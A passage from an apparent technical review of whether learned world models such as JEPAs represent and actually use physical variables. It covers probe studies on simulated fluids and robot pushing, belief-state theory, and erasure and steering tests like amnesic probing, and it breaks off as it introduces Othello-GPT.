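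CALIPER has no baselines for static training or false dynamics. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) includes both in its study of simulated two-dimensional fluids. Modgil pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code before opening the test data, and opened the data only once.

The simulated fluid swirls on a 64 by 64 grid and gradually slows. Its physical variables include enstrophy, which measures the total strength of the swirling, and palinstrophy, which measures how sharply the swirling varies from place to place. Modgil trained a JEPA to predict features of the flow one or four frames ahead and compared it with several networks that had the same encoder, including one that was untrained and one that predicted the velocity field directly.

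A third network had the same objective as the JEPA but was trained on false dynamics. Modgil took the same starting flows, split each into waves, and made every wave fade and shift according to random linear rules instead of the equations of fluid motion. The static network received no information about time. It learned to give similar features to two randomly shifted, rotated and reflected copies of a single frame.

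The hypothesis was that the JEPA organises its representation around fluid quantities better than an untrained network does. There were three criteria:

1. **Structure.** The probe's R² had to rise by at least 0.20, or the unexplained variance had to halve, for at least three of five quantities. One of the three had to be the Okubo–Weiss fraction, the share of the area where rotation outweighs stretching. This kept the JEPA from passing merely by measuring how strong the flow was.
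2. **Viscosity.** From the features of two successive frames, a probe had to decode the fluid's viscosity with an R² of at least 0.6, and at least 0.3 above the untrained network.
3. **Prominence.** Enstrophy had to have a correlation of at least 0.8 with one of the three slowest-changing directions in the representation, while the untrained network scored below 0.8 and at least 0.1 lower than the JEPA.

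The table gives averages over three training runs, as R² in the first six rows and as a correlation in the last. Many of these quantities decline with time, so for the first five rows Modgil removed whatever a probe could gain from knowing how late in the simulation a frame was.

| Quantity | Untrained | JEPA | Velocity predictor | False dynamics | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
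| Palinstrophy | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.733 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| Number of vortices | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Okubo–Weiss fraction | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.270 | 0.504 | 0.673 |
| Energy dissipation | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.191 |
| Viscosity | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.710 | 0.522 | 0.699 |
| Prominence of enstrophy | 0.514 | 0.356 | 0.821 | 0.470 | 0.486 |

The JEPA failed all three criteria. It made large gains over the untrained network on enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices, but not on the Okubo–Weiss fraction, and it scored below the untrained network on viscosity and prominence. The requirement for the Okubo–Weiss fraction was strict. Without it, both the JEPA and the network trained on false dynamics would have met the structure criterion.

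Training improved the JEPA's representation of enstrophy, cutting the unexplained variance from 27% with random weights to 7%. But there is no evidence here that predicting real fluid motion was responsible, since training on false dynamics left only 4% unexplained and training on single frames left less than 3%.

The viscosity scores are also a warning about probes that receive two frames. The static network scored 0.699 although it had learned nothing about time. In these flows, energy E falls at a rate set by the viscosity ν and the enstrophy Z:

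dE/dt = −2νZ

If a probe can read energy and enstrophy well from both frames, it could use this relation, at least approximately, to compare the frames itself.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The false dynamics changed more slowly from frame to frame, which made them easier to predict. The static network trained on shifted, rotated and reflected frames that the JEPA never received, so its lead may come from those transformations rather than from the lack of temporal information. The JEPA's validation loss was still falling slowly when training stopped. Each kind of encoder had three training runs, and all were small convolutional networks, so the ranking may not hold for a model the size of V-JEPA 2.

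The fluid test also resembles CALIPER's clean scene more than its varied one. Every flow occupies the same grid, with no camera movement or clutter. If video prediction helps most when the camera moves or the scene is cluttered, the fluid test would not have shown that benefit.

The results of the two studies may have the same explanation, that much of what training adds is insensitivity to irrelevant changes. The static network learned to ignore shifts and rotations, and V-JEPA 2 was the network least disturbed by changes of camera and lighting. Video prediction can teach this insensitivity, but so can other objectives. To test this idea, researchers could train otherwise identical networks on true dynamics, false dynamics and single frames, then compare them in scenes with a moving camera.

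### Readable and prominent variables

The prominence criterion addresses something that probe scores leave out. A variable is prominent if it dominates the main directions in which the representation varies, so that a researcher could find it without labels. Modgil measured this on simulations without viscosity, in which energy and enstrophy stay constant. The procedure looks for directions d in the representation that minimise

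(variance of d·h within a simulation) / (variance of d·h across simulations)

and checks whether any of the three best directions correlates with enstrophy. Enstrophy was highly readable from the JEPA, with an R² of 0.930, but its prominence was only 0.356. Energy had a prominence of 0.948 in the untrained network, simply because it is half the mean square of the velocities that the network receives. So a slow direction that tracks a conserved quantity is weak evidence that a network has learned any physics.

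A second pre-registered study suggests that prominence depends heavily on the training loss. Modgil trained autoencoders to reproduce the current frame, with and without the VICReg terms that keep features varied and uncorrelated. When the autoencoders reproduced velocities, these terms lowered the prominence of enstrophy from 0.86 to 0.52 and raised its readability from 0.862 to 0.933. When they reproduced vorticity, the local rate of rotation, prominence fell by only 0.15, short of the required 0.20, so the hypothesis about the VICReg terms failed. The terms also made the reconstructions about 25 times worse, which may account for part of the drop. Still, an autoencoder with no prediction task can make enstrophy prominent.

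*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* runs the probe's regression in reverse, predicting the network's features from the physical variables, and reports the share of the features' variance that this explains. For the positions of people and animals, the share was 0.18 in the trained DINOv3 and 0.02 in the untrained copy. Training therefore raised this share about tenfold, while it raised the ordinary probe score by a factor of about 1.4 when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation.

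Training sometimes lowers the reverse score. On two standard sets of rendered objects, the factors were easier to decode from the trained encoder but explained a smaller share of its variance. The untrained features varied along only a few directions, so a few factors could explain much of their variance. Among the DINOv3 models, the largest gave better position probes than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855), yet positions explained less of its variance (0.169 against 0.257). A general-purpose encoder has many other things to represent, so a low share is not necessarily a defect.

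Even when a variable is readable from a representation and prominent in it, changing the representation may not change the network's output. In an exploratory stage before the third study, Modgil shifted the representations of 21 autoencoders and velocity predictors along their first four principal components, 84 directions in all. The largest combined effect on the output's energy and spectral shape (the balance between large and small swirls) was 0.086 log units per standard deviation, or roughly 9%. This was below Modgil's threshold for a usable control, which was 0.1 at the time and later 0.2.

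A direction fitted with labels did no better. It predicted spectral shape with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the representation along it barely changed the decoded flow. The same kind of probe reached a correlation of 0.96 on an untrained encoder, so training added little to the probe's accuracy in this case.

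## Which variables prediction gives a network reason to keep

Training penalises a predictive network only for errors in its own targets, so the network can predict well without representing a variable that hardly affects those targets, even if the variable matters in the world. Lotter and colleagues argued that accurate prediction requires at least an implicit model of the objects in a scene, but that requirement need not extend to every physical variable.

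### The best prediction is an average

Suppose a network has a representation h of the past and predicts a target y. For a given h, the expected squared error of a prediction ŷ is

E[‖y − ŷ‖² | h] = ‖ŷ − E[y | h]‖² + E[‖y − E[y | h]‖² | h]

The last term does not depend on ŷ, so the best prediction is the conditional mean E[y | h], the average of all the futures compatible with h. This is why a network like PredNet blurs a thumb that might go up or down.

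If the representation also contained a hidden variable θ, the lowest possible error would fall by

E‖E[y | h, θ] − E[y | h]‖²

This is the mean squared distance by which knowing θ moves the best prediction. Knowing a variable that does not move the conditional mean does not lower the loss. For example, a rough floor might scatter a rolling ball to the left or right with equal probability. Roughness changes how far the predictions miss, but the best prediction is straight ahead on any floor. A loss that scores whole probability distributions would favour representing roughness, but squared error does not.

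Prediction gives a JEPA reason to keep a variable only if the variable changes the average of the learned features. Training also changes the encoder that produces these features, and the targets are easier to predict if the encoder leaves out unpredictable quantities. The anti-collapse term keeps the features varied but does not specify what they should vary with.

### A gliding object

How much a variable moves the mean can depend on how far ahead the network predicts. Tan and colleagues built PokeWorld, the simulated environment of *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, with objects whose drag coefficient γ lies between 0.5 and 4 per second. A gliding object with initial speed v₀ has speed v₀e^(−γt) after time t, so in time T it travels

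d = v₀(1 − e^(−γT)) / γ

In one simulated step of 0.05 s, the object travels 0.0494v₀ with the lowest drag and 0.0453v₀ with the highest, a difference of about 8%. Over sixteen steps, or 0.8 s, it travels 0.66v₀ and 0.24v₀, which differ by a factor of about 2.7. The absolute gap between the two distances grows about a hundredfold, so its contribution to a squared error grows about ten-thousandfold.

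For an object that starts at 0.62 units per second, the gap is about 3% of the object's radius after one step and nearly three times the radius after sixteen. A network that predicts only the next frame would lose very little accuracy by treating every object as having average drag.

Similarly, without drag, an error in the estimated velocity shifts the predicted position sixteen times as far after sixteen steps as after one. Getting velocity and drag right still lowers the next-step loss, but only slightly, and other errors can easily outweigh this reduction during training.

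### What an ideal predictor must track

A summary of the past is a sufficient statistic for the future if knowing the rest of the past would not change the predicted probability of any future event. One such summary is the belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state of the world given everything observed so far. If an agent wakes in one of two identical corridors, its belief state gives each corridor a probability of one half until the agent reaches a feature that distinguishes them.

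Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, explain why perfect next-step prediction would be enough in theory. The probability of a whole future is a product of next-step probabilities:

p(x₁, x₂, … | b₀) = p(x₁ | b₀) · p(x₂ | b₁) · …

where b₁ is the summary b₀ updated with the observation x₁. A network that gets every factor right can therefore predict the entire future. This requires whole distributions, though, and a network trained on squared error only needs the mean of each target.

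The theory specifies what information a predictor must keep but not how it must encode that information. Scrambling a belief state with any reversible function gives another sufficient statistic, and a complete recording of the past is also sufficient. A linear probe could fail on both. Gregor and colleagues raise the same problem for a memory that stores every past vector. Such a memory probably contains a map of the surroundings, even though their decoder extracted it poorly.

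*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trained networks contain belief states. In a simple grid world, an agent moved at random and observed only the 5 by 5 square around it. A recurrent network summarised its observations and actions, and a separate classifier decoded the agent's position and orientation from the summary. The decoded distribution, including its uncertainty, behaved as a belief state should. At first the probability was spread over many cells. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32, the probability narrowed to three neighbouring states, and about 20 steps later the uncertainty was gone.

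Guo and colleagues then trained networks in simulated 3D rooms, mazes and landscapes. Some networks predicted the next frame, while others used contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to distinguish the true future observation from one drawn at random from other data. In the landscapes, the contrastive network that received the agent's actions had a decoding loss for position and orientation of 3.35 when trained to predict one step ahead and 1.59 when trained to predict up to 30 steps ahead. Next-frame prediction had a loss of 1.83. But in a plain room with fixed objects, next-frame prediction did best, so a long horizon is not always necessary.

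Their most direct test of which variables prediction leads a network to keep used two objects placed at random in a small room. In one version, touching an object had no effect, while in the other it teleported the agent back to its starting point, abruptly changing what the agent saw. With teleporting, the decoding loss for object positions fell from 0.164 to 0.086 for the contrastive network with actions, and from 0.148 to 0.108 for the next-frame predictor. In the example episodes, the network without teleporting lost an object's position as soon as the agent turned away, while the network with teleporting kept it.

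An ideal predictor would remember the objects in both rooms, because the agent may turn round and see them again. The networks apparently kept the objects' positions only when this made a large difference to the predictions. According to Gregor and colleagues, this is because the last few frames almost determine the next one, so the training signal for remembering anything older is close to zero.

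Gregor and colleagues tested longer prediction horizons in randomly generated cities of coloured boxes. Predicting further ahead made both the agent's position and a map of the city easier to decode, up to a certain horizon. Networks trained with a contrastive loss gave the best position estimates but poor maps, while networks that generated probable future frames gave the best maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that an accurate location is enough to tell one moment from another, so a contrastive loss does little to make the network remember the buildings.

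### Belief states with a known geometry

With small artificial processes, researchers can calculate the exact belief states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict sequences of symbols from processes with a few hidden states. If the row vector η lists the probability of each hidden state, then after symbol x it becomes

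η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular hidden state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For a process with three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and together the possible beliefs form a fractal. Linear regression on the 64 activations of the transformer's final layer recovered this fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it.

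Another process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first helps determine the third. Beliefs that differ in the first bit can therefore give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer represents such beliefs differently, even though it doesn't need the distinction to predict the next symbol. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

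The regression found this geometry only in the joined activations of all the layers. The final layer alone did not contain it, as one might expect of a layer that only has to produce the next symbol. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that an intermediate layer of transformers trained on the three-state process contains a different fractal, which comes from how attention combines past symbols. So the form of the representation depends on the architecture, the layer and the belief state.

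### When a JEPA recovers the true variables

Under stronger assumptions, it is possible to prove that the form is linear. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a JEPA with the same kind of anti-collapse term as LeWorldModel, which pushes the features towards independent Gaussians of variance 1. In their idealised world, the N hidden variables z are also independent Gaussians of variance 1, and each changes from one observation to the next by

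z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the variables change. The network observes an unknown nonlinear function of z. Let h(z) be its N features. Training minimises E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping the features Gaussian.

Klindt and colleagues prove that the loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N and reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe can then read every variable exactly. The proof splits each feature into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. The correlation between successive values of the feature is

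w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive observations, but the quadratic part has only 0.81. Any nonlinear distortion therefore raises the loss.

They also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and probabilities that do not change over time, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. This excludes many examples in probing research. An angle spread evenly around a circle isn't Gaussian, and the distribution of a gliding object's speed changes as the object slows. The guarantee also requires each observation to determine every variable, so it does not cover a mass that can't be inferred from a single frame.

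In a test with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the results depended heavily on the training data. R² reached 0.95 with Gaussian joint angles. When Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on frames from recorded control episodes, the R² of a regression predicting the features from the angles never exceeded 0.50. Ordinary probes, which predict the angles from the features, did better at some frame spacings. They scored 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints with frames eight steps apart, but 0.71 and −0.03 with adjacent frames.

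Klindt and colleagues attribute the failure to several violations of the proof's assumptions, including the second joint moving faster than the first. The algebra of the proof suggests why this might matter. If the first angle has a correlation of 0.9 between frames and the second only 0.7, a quadratic function of the first angle has a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than the second angle's. An encoder can then lower its loss by representing the first angle twice and dropping the second. In the recorded episodes, the correlations meet this condition for frames up to about eight steps apart, and the second joint's angle becomes easy to decode at about that spacing.

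### PokeWorld and what its observations reveal

PokeWorld tests these ideas on variables that no single frame shows. A robot finger pushes a disc around a flat arena. Each episode has its own mass m (0.5 to 3), drag γ and contact stiffness k (500 to 6,000), none of which changes how the disc looks. The disc's velocity v follows

m dv/dt = k d^(3/2) n − γmv + f

where d is how far the finger presses into the disc, n is the direction of contact and f is any force from a wall.

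When the disc glides freely, the equation reduces to dv/dt = −γv. The mass cancels, so a network that sees only a glide can estimate the drag but not the mass. During a push, the disc's acceleration reveals only the ratio of force to mass, because doubling both would leave the motion unchanged. A network can infer the mass only if it observes a contact and has some information about the force, such as a touch reading or the command sent to the finger. Stiffness hardly changes the motion and mainly affects the height and duration of the force peak.

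A low probe score can mean that the observations never contained the variable. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* attributes one R² near zero to a label that could not be identified from the observations. Another result was poor, according to the paper, because the robot's wrist produced only a handful of points in the scan and neither training objective favoured keeping information about it.

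Tan and colleagues use a recovery reference to measure how much information the observations contain about each parameter. They train a supervised recurrent network to estimate the parameter from 16 steps of observations and report its R² on new episodes. On windows that include contact, the reference for mass is 0.41 when the network receives only the disc's visible path and the actions, and 0.71 when it also receives touch and the finger's position and velocity. A better estimator might recover more, so the reference is not an upper limit.

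*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) tests how much such observations help a predictor. In its simulation, T-shaped blocks look the same but differ in how hard they are to rotate, how much they bounce and how much friction they meet. Before each forecast, the system gives the block three test pushes and summarises its responses in eight numbers. On 512 new blocks, this summary reduced the error in predicting V-JEPA 2 features one second ahead by 11.6% to 12.8%. The summary did not help at the moment of contact, but it helped increasingly afterwards.

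They also prove a limit on that gain. Let ε be the lowest possible squared error given some information, C what the predictor observes without the test pushes, s the summary, θ the true parameters and P the future pose. Then

ε(C) ≥ ε(C, s) ≥ ε(C, θ) ≥ ε(C, P)

In their simulation, physics affects the features only by moving the block, so knowing the parameters cannot help an ideal predictor more than knowing where the block will be.

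### Receiving touch and predicting touch

Tan and colleagues trained JEPAs with the same architecture and data but different sensor streams, to separate the effect of receiving a stream from the effect of predicting it. Every network received images and actions and predicted its own features 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also received touch and proprioception (the finger's position and velocity), and some had to predict one or both. The table gives the R² of ridge probes on windows with contact, averaged over three training runs. The mass and stiffness probes predict log mass and log stiffness.

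| Sensor inputs besides images | Sensor targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Proprioception and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Proprioception | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| None | Proprioception and touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Proprioception and touch | Proprioception and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
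| Recovery reference, all streams | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The network that received touch without predicting it had all the information used to obtain the recovery reference of 0.78 for stiffness, yet a probe could not read stiffness from it. When touch was a prediction target, a probe could read stiffness whether or not touch was also an input. The conditional-mean argument implies this result, because stiffness changes the expected force peak but barely changes the expected image. A nonlinear probe gave nearly the same results for stiffness.

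Tan and colleagues also varied the weight of contact frames in the touch loss. At weights of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0, the R² for stiffness was 0.49, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. They did one training run per weight, but the steady decline closely links the result to the part of the target that depends on stiffness.

The image-only network scored 0.43 for stiffness, well above the recovery reference of −0.03 from vision and actions. The reference received only the disc's path, while the JEPA received images that also show the finger. The finger's movement against the disc may reveal the stiffness. If so, the reference underestimated how well stiffness can be recovered from the images.

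Mass and drag remained far below their references in all six networks. When Tan and colleagues trained a network directly on the parameters, its scores rose to 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness, so the architecture could make all three readable.

### Predicting further ahead

The horizon had a large effect on position and velocity. Tan and colleagues compared image-only networks with different prediction heads, the final layers that output the predictions. One version had three heads that all predicted the next step, with the same total loss weight as the multi-horizon version. This checks whether extra heads or a stronger prediction loss could explain the gain. The table gives the R² for position and then velocity:

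| Prediction heads | Single frames, strong anti-collapse term | Single frames, weak term | Frames and frame differences, weak term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, next step | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.40 |
| Three, all next step | 0.34 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.43 |
| Three, at 1, 4 and 16 steps | 0.90 / 0.35 | 0.99 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.78 |

Longer prediction horizons helped in every setting, and adding more next-step heads gave only part of the gain. The strength of the anti-collapse term could matter just as much. With a single next-step head, weakening this term raised the score for position from 0.05 to 0.85.

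*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) compares training objectives for robot manipulation and finds that predicting chunks of the future gives the highest linear R² for all four physical properties tested. The gains for the manipulated object's position must be small, because predicting masked features already scored 0.98 to 0.99.

### The same test on a real robot

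Tan and colleagues repeated the input and target comparison on RH20T, a collection of real robot recordings with cameras, proprioception and a wrist force sensor. The recordings have no labels for mass or drag, so the probes predicted force. On tasks absent from training, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 for the current force when the network received and predicted force, but −0.16 when it received force and predicted only visual features.

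The untrained network scored 0.91, so training without force as a target had made force unreadable when it was easy to read before. This may be because any force information in the features becomes part of what a JEPA has to predict, and the images and actions contain little information about it. For force 0.4 s ahead, the network that received and predicted force scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network and 0.46 for a supervised recurrent network. Predicting force therefore preserved the current force reading and added some information about future force.

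Making force a target was not enough by itself here to make the current force readable from the network. A network that predicted force from images alone scored −0.21 for the current force, though in PokeWorld a probe could read stiffness from image-only networks. Small grayscale images of a real arm may not show how hard it is pressing.

### Readouts and forecasts that disagree

To measure how strongly a network's forecasts depend on a parameter, Tan and colleagues regress both the forecast and the simulator's true outcome on that parameter, holding the starting state and the other parameters fixed. They then divide the two slopes:

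S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

A value of 1 means that the forecast changes with the parameter as much as it should, 0 means that it does not change with the parameter, and a negative value means that it changes in the wrong direction.

For the network that received and predicted every stream, a probe decoded drag better on pure glides than on windows with contact, but its score was still well below the recovery reference of 0.99. The network's forecasts of how far the disc would glide nevertheless followed drag once it had observed the disc slowing down, with a slope ratio of 1.04, although they were somewhat too short overall. Just after the finger released the disc, before any glide could reveal the drag, the ratio was between −0.06 and −0.01.

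The opposite mismatch appeared in a network with extra training targets designed to make each parameter easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the speed over four steps, which is −4γ × 0.05. A probe read drag almost perfectly on the same glides, but the network predicted longer glides for discs with higher drag, when higher drag should shorten them. This network also received the disc's true position and velocity and had a different prediction head, so the extra targets may not be the only cause.

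A cleaner comparison uses three networks with this head and these inputs: one without extra targets, one with them, and one that receives the true parameters. The table gives the probe's R² and the slope ratio for a test suited to each parameter. The test for mass uses the effect of a push on the disc's displacement, the test for stiffness uses the effect on peak force, and the test for drag uses the distance travelled after release.

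| Parameter | Measure | No extra targets | Extra targets | True parameters given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | Probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | Probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made drag much easier to decode but barely changed the forecasts. Results for stiffness were better on both measures, probably because peak force was a prediction target. Even with the true parameters as input, the forecasts for mass and drag varied only about half as much as they should have, so missing information cannot be the whole problem.

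Tan and colleagues conclude that the prediction head's training objective is the main limit. They froze the network that had been trained with extra targets and trained new heads on simulated pushes. A head trained to predict future features had a relative error of 0.34 for the effect of a push. A head trained directly on that effect had an error of 0.19, close to the 0.15 of a supervised model that received the true parameters.

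The lower error alone does not show that the new head used mass. On the network without extra targets, a head trained on the effect also reached an error of 0.19, but its slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, so it had learned to predict pushes better while making almost no use of the disc's mass. On the network with extra targets, the ratio was 0.60, so making mass more readable did help once the head had a suitable objective.

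### Adding physical targets

Researchers can also train the encoder to output physical quantities alongside its usual predictions. This reliably makes those quantities readable, but its effect on planning varies.

Adding physical targets helped most clearly in a case where the original network had dropped something essential. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on scenes with a white ball that bounced by itself and a red ball that moved only in response to actions. Distances between representations correlated at 0.42 with differences in the white ball's position and at −0.01 with differences in the red ball's. The planner chooses actions by comparing these distances, so it had almost no information about the ball it was supposed to move. Adding targets based on the balls' positions raised the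 success rate from 1.1% to 92.4%.

In other cases, making a physical variable easier to decode made little difference to task success. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, added physical state as a training target for a network from which a probe could already read object position with an R² of 0.978. The R² rose to 0.991, but success on a set of robot tasks stayed at about 54%. They then trained a second encoder on the simulator's physical states and required predictions from either encoder to match the future features of both. Success rose to 78.2%, while the R² for object position stayed at 0.978. A new predictor trained on the frozen visual features also accumulated much less error, which suggests that the features had become easier to predict forward in time.

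In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split. In LeWorldModel, the rotation of a robot's gripper was almost unreadable, with a correlation of at most 0.11. Adding targets for the robot's state and for the change in its joint angles between frames raised that correlation to 0.98. It also raised planning success after brief planner training from 80.7% to 95.0%. The state targets alone raised the average correlation for the robot's state from 0.68 to 0.93, but planning success only to 81.3%. The joint-change targets alone raised planning success to 93.3%, even though the average correlation for the state barely changed (0.69).

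## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A network uses a variable if its output depends on that variable. A probe score cannot show this, because making a variable easier to decode sometimes leaves the network's forecasts or planning almost unchanged. To test for use directly, researchers edit the activations at one layer, run the rest of the frozen network on the edited activations, and check how the output changes.

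### Erasing, swapping and steering

Let h be the representation of a clip of the turning mug, and let u be the speed probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The probe's reading of the speed is u·h, up to a scale and an offset. Researchers edit u·h in three ways.

Erasing removes it:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

If the network needs the speed, its predictions should get worse. Swapping, also called interchange, replaces the number with its value from another clip, the donor, whose representation is h_d:

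h′ = h + (u·h_d − u·h)u

If the first mug turns 6° per frame and the donor's turns 2°, the predicted frame should show the first mug 2° further round instead of 6°. Steering adds a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αu

The predicted mug should then turn faster or slower, depending on the sign of α. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, the main difference between these tests is that erasing the information tests whether the output gets worse without it, while swapping it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

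Any edit can disturb a network, so each test needs a comparison with edits unrelated to speed. The usual control repeats the edit along random directions, with the same size of change or the same number of directions removed. A second control fits the probe to shuffled speeds and edits along the direction it finds. Random directions can be too weak a control if the activations hardly vary along them, so *Refit the Probe* also uses random directions along which the activations' variance is within 20% of their variance along the probe direction.

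Steering along a variable's probe direction must also change the output in the way that variable would. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) steered a transformer that predicts frames of the Atari game Breakout by pushing its activations along probe directions for the positions of the ball and paddle. The size of the push correlated at about 0.97 with the size of the change in the network's predictions, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these positions. But a harder push in almost any direction would change the predictions more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and the correlation does not show whether the predicted ball or paddle moved.

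### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from the language model BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property, with weight matrix W.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which all of the classifier's weighted sums are zero.
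3. Fit a new classifier to what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The task was easy because BERT received the words themselves.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
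|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure.

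The large drops are harder to interpret because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them leaves very little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasure had removed more than the property by giving BERT the true labels back and retraining its output layer. If only the property was missing, this should have restored the original accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 74%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

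Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing those INLP found, which leaves no evidence that BERT used either property. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the class's average activations and the average of the rest. Erasing grammatical relations this way meant removing 41 directions and lowered word accuracy to 79%, compared with 94% after removing 41 random directions. So BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original fall to 7% suggested.

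### Why removing one direction is not enough

For a continuous variable such as speed, removing a single direction can defeat every linear regression, but it has to be the right direction. Let c be the vector of covariances between each activation and the speed. Projecting out c makes all these covariances zero, and no linear probe can then do better than guess the mean. The probe's own weights are roughly

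w = Σ⁻¹c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. These weights usually point in a different direction from c, because regression adjusts for correlations among the activations. Projecting out w therefore leaves some covariance with speed, which a new probe can exploit.

*Refit the Probe* shows that removing a probe's direction can be a badly misleading test of whether a network uses a variable. Its simplest example is a representation that contains a variable twice, h = (y, y), with a probe that reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if it relies on the first copy and doesn't change if it relies on the second. Since y is still present in both cases, neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

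The paper tested this on 60 small networks trained to track a state. In one task, the state was whether a string had contained an odd number of 1s so far (its parity). In another, it was the combined effect of a series of permutations. After removing one probe direction, the paper fitted a new probe to the edited activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

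On parity and permutations, removing one direction eliminated less than 5% of the networks' accuracy above chance, as though they barely used the state. Removing all the directions found by INLP eliminated 78% to 98% of that accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%.

These networks were trained to output the state that the probe reads, so they must depend on it by the final layer. They are a good check on the method because the right answer was known, and removing one direction gave the wrong one. For the same reason, the result is little evidence about variables that a network was never trained to output.

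Even complete linear erasure can fail to remove a variable. In one network trained on parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the task. Because the edit was at the last layer, the activations must still have contained the parity in a nonlinear form.

Testing only the layer with the best probe score could miss the layer where removing the probe's direction has the largest effect. In Pythia-160M, a language model fine-tuned to track the depth of nested brackets, the probe was almost perfect at the last of the twelve layers. But removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy most, by 30 points, four layers earlier.

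If erasing a variable does not change the network's predictions, the result is informative only if a newly fitted probe also fails to read the variable. Even then, it shows only that the network does not need the linearly readable form of the variable at that layer, since it may get the same information from another source.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The clearest evidence that a network uses what a probe can read comes from Othello-GPT. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, but the network receives only the list of moves played so far.

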